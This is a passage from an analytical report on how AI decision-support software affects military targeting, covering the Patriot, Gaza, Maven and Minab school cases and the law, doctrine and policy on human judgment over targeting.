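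The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's record in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). Patriot had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles it faced, but coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in the same airspace, so even a very low error rate was dangerous. Suppose the software recognised all nine missiles and mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise about four false alarms, so nearly a third of its 13 alarms would be for friendly aircraft. A crew trained to expect waves of missiles would be wrong to assume that each alarm was almost certainly a missile.

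The inquiries agree on most of this and differ only in emphasis. In the Tornado case, the missile crew had a strong argument for firing, because they had a minute to decide and no friendly signal, and a real anti-radiation missile would have killed them if they had waited. That does not excuse the people who left the criteria so broad.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli military has used software to produce targets much faster. It acknowledges one system, the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures for attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that Israel had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a machine had since produced 100 in a day, about half of which were attacked.

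Most of the controversy concerns Lavender, a system that reportedly identified suspected militants. *'Lavender'* (2024), an article by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, is based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system scored Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects early in the war that began in October 2023. According to the officers, the military approved wide use of the list after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 percent correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

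If the figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were there by mistake. Not everyone on the list was attacked, so this isn't an estimate of wrongful deaths. The 90 percent measures only how often analysts agreed that a person had links to an armed group. It doesn't measure whether the person was a lawful target, whether they still had the phone the system followed, or who else was in the building. The officers also said the score needed to count as a militant changed from time to time. Lowering it would add people with weaker evidence against them, so an accuracy rate measured at the old threshold would no longer apply.

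The officer who described the 20-second check also said he handled dozens of names a day. At that pace, 50 names would take only 17 minutes, so volume alone doesn't explain such a short check. He may have had other duties, or his superiors may have told him that a longer check was unnecessary, as the officers' general account suggests.

The Israeli military denies the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. A database that ranks people by the evidence against them could fit both accounts of the system, but the accounts clearly conflict over how much checking took place.

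Nobody outside the military can settle that question from public evidence. The Guardian's report isn't independent confirmation, because it used the same officers' testimony, which Abraham had shared with it. The six officers have direct experience, but what they described may be true of their own units and not of the rest of the army. The military could easily refute the 20-second claim by releasing the times at which its analysts opened and approved each record, but it hasn't done so.

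### Iran, 2026: more than 1,000 targets in a day

The American air campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Central Command ran the campaign. General Michael Kurilla, a former head of the command, told ABC 17 News that it had built a system able to strike over a thousand targets every 24 hours. The Maven Smart System was central to it.

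On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children, while Klare gives a total of over 170. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* notes that there is no final count. President Trump told reporters on 7 March that Iran had done it. The next day, according to ProPublica, the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking beside the school. Within days, a preliminary US military inquiry found the United States responsible, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report carried by Oman Observer. The US government has still not publicly accepted responsibility.

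The missiles hit the building they were aimed at. Amnesty International UK found that guided weapons had directly struck the school and 12 structures in the Revolutionary Guard compound next door. The school stood on land that had once belonged to the compound, and the American target record still listed the school as a military site. Commercially available satellite images showed that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the compound by 2017. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings.

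Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that at least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a tool not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Others reviewed the building over the years, but nobody corrected its database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, and its automated replacement is years late. According to a letter published by Senator Kaine's office, officials kept revalidating the school as a legitimate military target.

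As the war approached, the wrong record went into Maven with the other candidate targets. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased investigation told the Los Angeles Times that the site "ultimately emerged" as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Work on target lists that had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts took several minutes with Maven. The officials also said some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir said it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

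No one from the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm, who might have questioned the target, reviewed the school. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut those teams by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. With ten 12-hour days to review 1,000 targets, a team of ten could spend 72 minutes on each, and one person about seven. An hour would be enough to compare an old image with a recent one, although the officials are unsure whether a review would have caught the mistake. The military can also check the intelligence behind a target through an optional procedure called target vetting, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started it for the school.

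### Data, people or AI?

Nearly every account, including those of US officials, links the strike to outdated data. The sources also say that people failed to update the record, connect the databases or recheck the building before the attack.

Some sources link the strike to AI, but less directly. Klare writes that the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but he also calls AI's role unclear. The officials quoted in September blamed overreliance on Maven and said the site emerged from it as a recommended target. None of these accounts shows that an algorithm analyzed the school and classified it as military, or whether software or a person ranked it for the first day. The best-supported conclusion is that the error came from people and old databases and entered the attack plan through Maven, while some staff assumed the software would have caught it.

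This also reconciles the September account with what officials told the New York Times in March, that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported much the same. Semafor's military experts described a target list that the command had built up over decades, with human reviewers checking targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. An old error on such a list could go uncorrected under both the old process and the new software. But most of these sources are anonymous, and many have a reason to prefer one explanation. Staff may want to blame the tool or the cuts, and the company would rather blame the data.

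Maven's weakness at recognising objects doesn't seem to have mattered here, because correctly identifying the building as a building would not have changed its entry in the target database. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in bad conditions, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures may be out of date.

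Accounts also conflict on what the planners thought they were hitting. The September account refers to a Revolutionary Guard facility, and a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) mentions an arms depot. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that, according to United Nations investigators, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there. These explanations call for different remedies, since an old building record needs updating, while a report of a person's whereabouts needs checking within hours.

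The UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime and that American forces had acted recklessly. They found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quotes a journalist who doubts Iran's casualty figures and accuses Iran of using the school as a shield.

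The Pentagon's report on the Iran school strike could answer many of these questions. The investigating officer, an Air Force general from outside the command, submitted it in April, and in October officials planned to hold it until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Both houses of Congress are considering measures to force its release. The report was still unpublished after nine months of war, according to Lebanon 24's *تقرير أميركي*, an Arabic summary of an article in The Atlantic.

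### Time, training, screens and volume

| | Vincennes | Patriot | Gaza | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under four minutes for the captain | About a minute for the Tornado | About 20 seconds per name, by one officer's account | Minutes to prepare target lists, after years in which anyone could have corrected the record |
| Training | No earlier experience of a real gun battle | Taught to react fast and trust the system | Little public information | Some staff expected a check that the software didn't provide |
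| Screen | Altitude figures with no sign of a climb or descent | Friendly aircraft shown as missiles | Reportedly a score for each person | An old classification, apparently without a warning |
| Volume | One aircraft during a gun battle | About 41,000 friendly flights and nine missile attacks | Reportedly up to 37,000 names | More than 1,000 targets in the first day |

Time pressure explains the air-defence cases better than the others. The captain of the Vincennes and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed they were about to be hit, and waiting could have been fatal. The school was a fixed building, and the United States chose when to attack. Time was short there because of the decision to hit so many targets at once, so a commander could have eased the pressure by postponing strikes on the targets with the oldest records.

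The airliner might have been saved if the operators had trusted the machine's data more, and the Tornado might have been saved if they had trusted its classifications less. It isn't clear that either change would have helped at Minab, where some staff relied on a function that Maven apparently didn't have. The laboratory experiments on over-reliance don't cover this error, because they mostly measure whether people accept wrong advice. A simple remedy is to tell users what the software doesn't check. At the river, for example, the screen could show that the record of a barracks on the eastern road comes from a nine-year-old survey, and the software could leave the barracks out of any ranking until somebody had looked at a new image.

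If one target record in 1,000 is wrong, a force that hits 13,000 targets will hit about 13 wrong ones. Staff used to work through targets slowly, which limited the damage an old error could do. Software has sped up the work, and the number of targets has grown much faster than the number of people who check them.

### Could faster analysis spare civilians?

Defenders of these systems argue that people with poor information and too little time also kill civilians. In August 2021, long before Maven had its present role, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, because the military misidentified them. A Lawfare article that mentions the strike argues that the problem at Minab lies in the Pentagon's practices, not in whether it used AI. According to Klare, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools help leaders "cut through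 the noise" and make smarter decisions.

The Minab strike gives this argument some support. A program could have compared the 2019 remark with the target database in a fraction of a second, if anyone had connected the two. Some targeting experts want software to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has also tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

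But a lower error rate can still lead to more deaths if the number of strikes rises. Suppose a staff hits 300 targets a day and two in 1,000 are wrong, or 0.6 wrong strikes a day. If software halves the error rate but lets the staff hit 1,000 targets a day, wrong strikes rise to one a day. The defenders could reply that the extra strikes may shorten the war, which may mean fewer deaths. That is possible, but the war with Iran lasted for months after its very fast start.

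"Some anomalies" is too vague to show how well the new check works. Running it on the target list from 27 February to see whether it flags the school would be a weak test, because its developers built it after the strike. A better test would use other buildings that changed purpose, chosen by people outside the company, and would also count false alarms. If the program flags 5 percent of 13,000 targets, staff can manage the 650 reviews only if they are given time for them.

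To test the larger claim, Central Command would need to record four things for every proposed target, including those it rejected: the age of the newest image, what the software recommended, how long each person spent reviewing it, and what investigators later found at the site. Researchers could then compare civilian deaths per strike with and without the software's help. They would have to match the targets closely, because an isolated radar is easier to strike safely than an office in a town, and commanders may use the software more for one kind than the other.

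A random audit would be quicker. Independent analysts could take 300 records from the list and check each building against new images, without knowing what the software had recommended. If they found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, or about 130 wrong targets among 13,000. If they checked 3,000 records and found no errors, that upper limit would fall to about 13 wrong targets.

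## What do doctrine and law ask of the person who decides?

Comparing a target with a recent image is good practice and, in many cases, a legal duty. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, places that duty on people, whatever software they use. Doctrine and national policy add requirements, but governments wrote many of these for weapons, and it is often unclear how far they apply to software that only gives advice.

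### What an attacker must verify

The main legal text is the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to it, but its core rules on attacks still bind them as customary law, which develops from the settled practice of states.

The principle of distinction allows attacks only on fighters, on civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and on military objectives. A building is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at that time. A farmhouse that is a lawful target in the morning can therefore stop being one by evening. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

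The rules on precautions matter most for decision support. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. A staff planning to hit a building tomorrow can check far more than a gunner facing a missile ninety seconds away.

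Suppose the software at the river labels a farmhouse on the eastern road an enemy command post, with 85 percent confidence. Even if that score is well calibrated, three in twenty farmhouses labeled this way are not command posts. The law sets no percentage at which a target becomes lawful, but it requires an attacker to presume, in case of doubt, that a house is in civilian use. The Pentagon's law of war manual has contained a similar presumption since 2023.

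If there is time, the commander should find out what the figure is based on and look for evidence of another kind. The software may have relied on radio signals from the night before. Military vehicles in the yard are perhaps four times as likely at a command post as at an ordinary farm, so if drone footage then shows them, the probability of a command post rises to about 96 percent. A family hanging out washing is perhaps ten times as likely at an ordinary farm, so if the footage shows that instead, the probability falls to about 36 percent.

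Proportionality is harder to support with software because there is no agreed way to weigh civilian lives against military advantage. A program may estimate that a strike would kill three civilians on average. That could mean three people who are certainly in the house, or a one-in-ten chance that thirty people are sheltering in the cellar. A commander should know which it is, and must then judge whether destroying the command post is worth the risk. Any score the program gives for military advantage will depend on weights that somebody chose earlier, perhaps for a different battle.

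Courts judge such decisions by what the attacker knew or could have known at the time. In the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. Better software could make this standard more demanding. If a program can compare a target with last week's satellite image in a few seconds, the comparison has become feasible, and a commander will find it harder to justify skipping it. It is less clear whether a remark in an unconnected database counts as available. The armed force possesses the remark, but a staff officer may have no practical way to find it.

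An officer who fails in the duty to verify may not have committed a crime, because the war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent, or recklessness in the view of some courts. Commanders can be guilty of subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent, but only if a subordinate committed one. If six people each make a small careless mistake and the software combines them into one recommendation, there may be no individual to convict. The state remains responsible for any breach, which may lead to compensation, but the next officer seldom learns from this what to do differently.

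### The Red Cross's recommendations

In its observations on Holland Michel's report, the ICRC accepts that commanders may use computer analysis, and that doing so may help them meet their duty to assess information from all available sources. But it holds that people must make the legal determinations, and that relying on a single system's output to decide that something is a lawful target is unlikely to satisfy the law.

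The ICRC is most cautious about tools that predict or recommend. It gives a hypothetical example in which a system reports with 85 percent confidence that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank that poses a threat, and recommends striking it with long-range artillery. The 85 percent might apply only to the identification of the tank, not to the threat or the recommendation.

The ICRC wants designers and armed forces to make sure that users can understand a system's output, challenge it and cross-check it against another source. Users should also know the system's built-in assumptions and biases, and have enough time to deliberate. The ICRC cites American military guidance that recommends "tactical patience", a deliberate slowing of the pace, to reduce civilian casualties.

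These recommendations are sensible but hard to enforce, because none of them includes a number. A headquarters that gives its officers 72 seconds per target can claim that this is "sufficient" time. The cross-checking recommendation is the easiest to audit, since a log can record whether an officer opened a second source before approving a strike.

### Mission command and Directive 3000.09

American doctrine already assumes that commanders will delegate many decisions. Under mission command, subordinates act on the commander's intent without waiting for permission, and the commander remains responsible for the result. This works because a company commander can ask questions, refuse an unlawful order and face a court martial. A program can do none of these in any useful sense. A battalion commander who lets planning software decide which targets matter most is still fully responsible for a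 choice that the software partly made.

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The updated text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) adds that anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

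It sets conditions, and an official told Breaking Defense in 2023 that it doesn't prohibit any particular weapon. The original version connected the rules to intent. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it defined an unintended engagement as one that causes damage the human operators did not intend, including collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. By that definition, a lawful shell that wrecks the bridge at the river could count as an unintended engagement.

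In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive leaves out systems such as Maven because it covers weapons, not software that advises people. They think the assumption that advisory systems preserve human judgment is flawed, because the software structures the decision before the human gets involved.

Their reading of the directive is largely right, but the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as cueing and prioritising targets for an operator. The directive therefore covers a missile launcher that ranks targets on its own screen. It appears not to apply to a separate program that ranks the same targets and sends the list to the launcher's crew, although the crew sees much the same screen.

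One proposal is to update the directive so that one named person answers for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. A second would require people to review each machine-generated target at every stage of targeting, and a third would have lawyers review the software as a "means or method of warfare", as they review new weapons. Reviewing 1,000 targets at three stages would take 500 hours at ten minutes per check, so a force would need more reviewers before it adopted the second proposal.

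They also want systems to preserve a readable record of the model's reasoning. This would help investigators, but a log of the data the system used and its settings at the time would be more reliable, since a model's written reasons may leave out what influenced its answer.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and argues for treating the whole software kill chain as a weapon system. One objection is that a kill chain includes maps, weather forecasts and fuel tables, and a full weapons review for every update to these would be slow and mostly pointless. Reviewing programs by function would avoid this. A program that nominates people or buildings for attack would need a review, while a program that predicts cloud would need one only if another program used its forecast to choose a weapon automatically.

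### American policy in 2026

Three documents from 2026 favour speed and say much less about how people should check the results. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) recounts that the first, the Pentagon's January AI strategy, aims for an "AI-first" fighting force. The strategy told officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning systems that don't fully do what their users intend. It also required AI contracts to allow any lawful use, the phrase at the centre of the dispute with Anthropic.

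In April the Pentagon approved new joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to attack. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the document is unclassified but unpublished. A new chapter on the future describes a move from today's systems, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms used for the gun at the bridge, the human goes from being in the loop to being on the loop. The chapter also says that future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

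The same document warns that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. According to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the story, it also tells forces to avoid depending too heavily on AI output without human control. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". The warning and the reply can both be true, since the reply describes the present and the warning a possible future. But the reply doesn't specify which decisions are critical, or whether they include leaving vehicles off the list a commander sees.

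The third document is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and review it every year. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending and urged the Pentagon to tighten its definitions. No updated text seems to be public, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to the rules.

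The memorandum requires testing, and national security agencies must make sure their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A system would meet that definition if a commander could watch it on a screen and switch it off, even without the time to judge any single recommendation. The memorandum also holds commanders accountable "at every level of command", but the obligations in that passage concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. It doesn't specify who is responsible if a strike hits the wrong building.

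It also cancelled a Biden-era presidential memorandum from 2024 and the accompanying guidance, which had barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they tested the system rigorously and had the estimates overseen by trained people. The Pentagon may keep a similar practice in its own procedures.

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a survey that partly shows how far the military follows its existing guidelines. The office surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and improving tactical decisions. It compared the projects with a 2021 memo that has six tenets for responsible AI, among them oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. KJZZ reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements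 weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment.

Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for all 300, and some were at an early stage. The staffing figures are stronger evidence. The office that helps teach the guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023, and by February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, about one for every hundred projects. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and don't have the force of a department instruction.

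### What Congress has passed and proposed

Congress makes most of its rules for the military in the annual defence authorisation act. According to LawAI, the act for fiscal year 2026, now in force, requires the Pentagon to create a steering committee on advanced AI and a standard method for assessing the models it uses. The act leaves officers' use of those models mostly to policy.

The drafts for fiscal year 2027 go further. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the text the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. Systems would have to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. People would have to be able to intervene or shut the systems down, and the systems would have to record the data and logic behind target selection. Testers would try them in realistic conditions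 against an adaptive enemy, and a central repository would collect failures and near misses. The text would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Records of target selection would be the most useful of these for decision support, because an investigator could see what the software recommended and why it ranked a target first. But the same committee text relies on an office for testing whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

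Much of the Senate text comes from a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The version published by the U.S. Senate (2026) sorts autonomous weapons into two levels by how much they would endanger human life if they failed to act as designed. That criterion is hard to apply to a system that recommends targets, because the system harms people only through what officers do with its advice. It may also act exactly as designed on an outdated record, as seems possible at Minab. Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) reports that the bill would require human oversight "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". A single threshold could hide large differences in reliability between kinds of target and between day and night.

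Other bills address advisory software more directly:

| Measure | What it would ask of the person who decides | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate authorisation bill, S.4784 | Exercise appropriate human judgment, with the means to intervene | Out of committee; a vote to begin debate failed 50–46 on 14 July |
| House authorisation bill, H.R.8800 | Depends on the final compromise with the Senate | Passed the House 216–212 on 22 July |
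| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act | Verify machine-generated targets with a non-AI source for five years | Introduced in the House on 17 July |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Act as the designated decision-maker for "lethal targeting support", able to override the system | Introduced in the Senate on 2 June |

The third measure, reported in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), is the most concrete, because a commander would know what to do and an auditor could check whether it was done. But the non-AI source it requires may also be wrong. The entry that listed the Minab school as a military site came from a database that people had kept by hand, so it might have passed as the second source. Requiring a recent and independent source would make the rule stronger. The bill's exemption for missile defence makes sense because crews there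 may have only a minute.

Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) explains the fourth measure, by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, which is one of the few to name targeting support among the decisions that need a human with documented authority. Another Senate bill, S.4697, would widen the definition of an autonomous weapon. The text published by the U.S. Congress covers a weapon that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human help. A weapon that only identifies targets would therefore count, but a separate advisory program still might not be a "weapon system".

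None of these proposals is law. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing of 17 November, reports that staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a final authorisation act. Bills that Congress has not enacted by 3 January 2027 will expire. Democrats will then control both houses, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, so the ideas in his bill would probably return if this year's text fails.

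### Britain and NATO

British policy is less tied to weapons. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) sets five principles for all military AI: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. They apply to a program that ranks courses of action just as they do to a drone. The policy requires that people be clearly responsible for the outcomes of AI, and that those who work with a system understand it well enough for their role. It opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement".

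The ministry turned these principles into instructions in *JSP 936* (2024), on dependable AI. The instructions cover a system from design and data through testing, use and retirement. Each major defence organisation has to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, who oversees whether its projects follow the rules. The public and Parliament can question that person about a faulty system, but whether a particular officer was careless in a given incident remains a matter for military and criminal law.

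NATO adopted six principles for AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Its members agreed to test AI within well-defined uses throughout its life, and to be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The limit to well-defined uses is good for decision support, because a model tested for summarising reports has not been shown to rank targets reliably, even if both functions appear in the same window.

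In March 2025 NATO bought its own version of Maven for its operational headquarters, so the principles now apply to a fielded system. NATO depends largely on its members to carry out the principles, and the members have different legal obligations. Most are parties to the 1977 Protocol, but the United States and Turkey are not. A British and an American officer could therefore assess the same recommendation under somewhat different rules, though in practice the customary rules on verifying targets are close enough that both should usually make the same checks.

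### China

China's leaders expect what they call "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI is built into sensing, command and weapons much as computer networks are now. The government's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". This official doctrine predicts how war will change, but it gives no public rule for what a battalion commander must check before accepting an AI recommendation.

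Chinese research on command often aims at human-machine collaborative decision-making, in which the machine searches, calculates and drafts while the commander supplies judgment, creativity and the final choice. Chinese military writers disagree about how long this division can last. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the American researcher Elsa Kania described some who expected combat to become too fast for human thought, forcing people to leave more of the command to machines. PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, argued instead in a New Year's Eve commentary that commanders should make the decisions and AI should assist them and carry out their plans. Such a commentary shows what the military's leadership is willing to have published, but it isn't an order, and commanders can't be punished for going against it.

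The commentary also simplifies who decides in a Chinese headquarters. People's Liberation Army units have a political commissar alongside the commander, and a Communist Party committee makes the major decisions collectively. Software that produced a recommendation in seconds would put pressure on this arrangement as well as on the commander's judgment. But the Party has a strong reason to keep machines from commanding, because its control over the army depends on controlling the people in it.

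There is little public evidence about fielded Chinese systems, and the technical papers on plan recommendation and intent recognition mostly describe prototypes and simulations. Chinese officers write more freely about American software. 中国军网's *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型*, a PLA Daily article of October 2026, credits Maven with cutting the kill chain to minutes. It also says that jamming, cover in cities and decoys make Maven's identifications less accurate, and that at a high tempo its output may overload commanders and make their decisions worse. The criticism about overload applies equally to any Chinese system with the same purpose, although the article doesn't say so.

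In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, China proposed in 2022 to treat a weapon as unacceptable if it had all five of these features: it is lethal, is fully autonomous, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and evolves by itself beyond human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon. A program that recommends targets to an officer falls far outside this definition, even if its advice is poor or the officer is rushed.

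### United Nations resolutions

The UN General Assembly has handled autonomous weapons and military AI in separate resolutions. In its first resolution on autonomous weapons, adopted by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. It adopted a third in December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with the United States voting against. These resolutions keep negotiations going but contain no ban.

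Resolution 79/239, passed in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, is more relevant to commanders' software because it covers AI in the military domain generally. It affirms that international law, including humanitarian law, applies throughout the life of military AI systems, which would include a planning tool's training data and settings as well as its use in battle. It also encourages states to discuss the opportunities and risks. General Assembly resolutions don't bind states, and this one mostly restates existing law, so it would give an officer at the river no new duty.

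### Comparing the texts

| Text | Who decides | What people must be able to explain | What needs testing | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Whoever plans or decides on the attack | The basis for treating the target as lawful | New weapons, means and methods of warfare, for parties to the Protocol | Individuals for crimes, the state for breaches |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Commanders and operators, with "appropriate" judgment | How the weapon works, to the personnel who need to know | Weapons, in realistic conditions | Whoever authorises, directs or operates the weapon |
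| Senate draft (2026) | Commanders and operators, with "ultimate human responsibility" | The data and logic behind target selection | Covered systems, against an adaptive enemy | Commanders and operators |
| British policy | People, with "context-appropriate" involvement | AI systems and their outputs, as each role requires | All military AI, throughout its life | People with clearly assigned responsibility |
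| NATO principles | People, with "appropriate" judgment and care | AI applications, through review and traceable sources | AI within defined uses, throughout its life | People, under national arrangements |
| Chinese public statements | The commander, according to PLA Daily | Little public detail | Little public detail | Little public detail |

All the texts require a person to remain responsible. They differ most on whether their detailed rules cover advisory software. The British and NATO rules clearly do, while those in the American directive mostly don't, although the United States has the largest such system in use. The law of armed conflict applies to every attack, but it regulates the attacker's conduct, not the design of the software.

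### What counts as a human decision

None of these texts defines how much a person must do before the decision counts as theirs. Paul Lushenko, whose survey of officers measured trust in AI, told the Small Wars Journal (2026) that "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment" are open to interpretation. Another expert in the same article, Tsotniashvili, thinks the ambiguity helps those who deploy the systems.

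Suppose the software at the river proposes 40 targets. The commander could approve the whole list with one click. An officer could look at each label for 20 seconds, which would take about 13 minutes in total, or spend ten minutes per target examining the sources behind it, which would take six hours and 40 minutes. In all three cases, a spokesman could truthfully say that a human had decided.

The United States has a serious argument for keeping the wording loose. It told the UN talks in 2018 that the right level of judgment varies between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. No single rule would be strict enough to protect a house and still loose enough for a ship to survive a missile attack.

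The person who approves a strike can leave some of the checking to others. Generals have long relied on analysts, and the legal duty to verify targets falls on planners as well as on whoever gives the order. Approving a list of 40 targets with a single click can be responsible if the commander knows that named officers examined each one that morning, but it is reckless if the commander only assumes that someone did, or that the software would have flagged a problem.

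Armed forces could keep the flexible standard but have commanders write down, before an operation, what "appropriate" means for each kind of target. At the river, an order might allow one officer to approve fire on a vehicle shooting at the bridge, based on video less than two minutes old. For a building, it might require approval from two people, an image from the same day and a lawyer's advice. An investigator could then compare the order with the software's log to see who had looked at what, and for how long.
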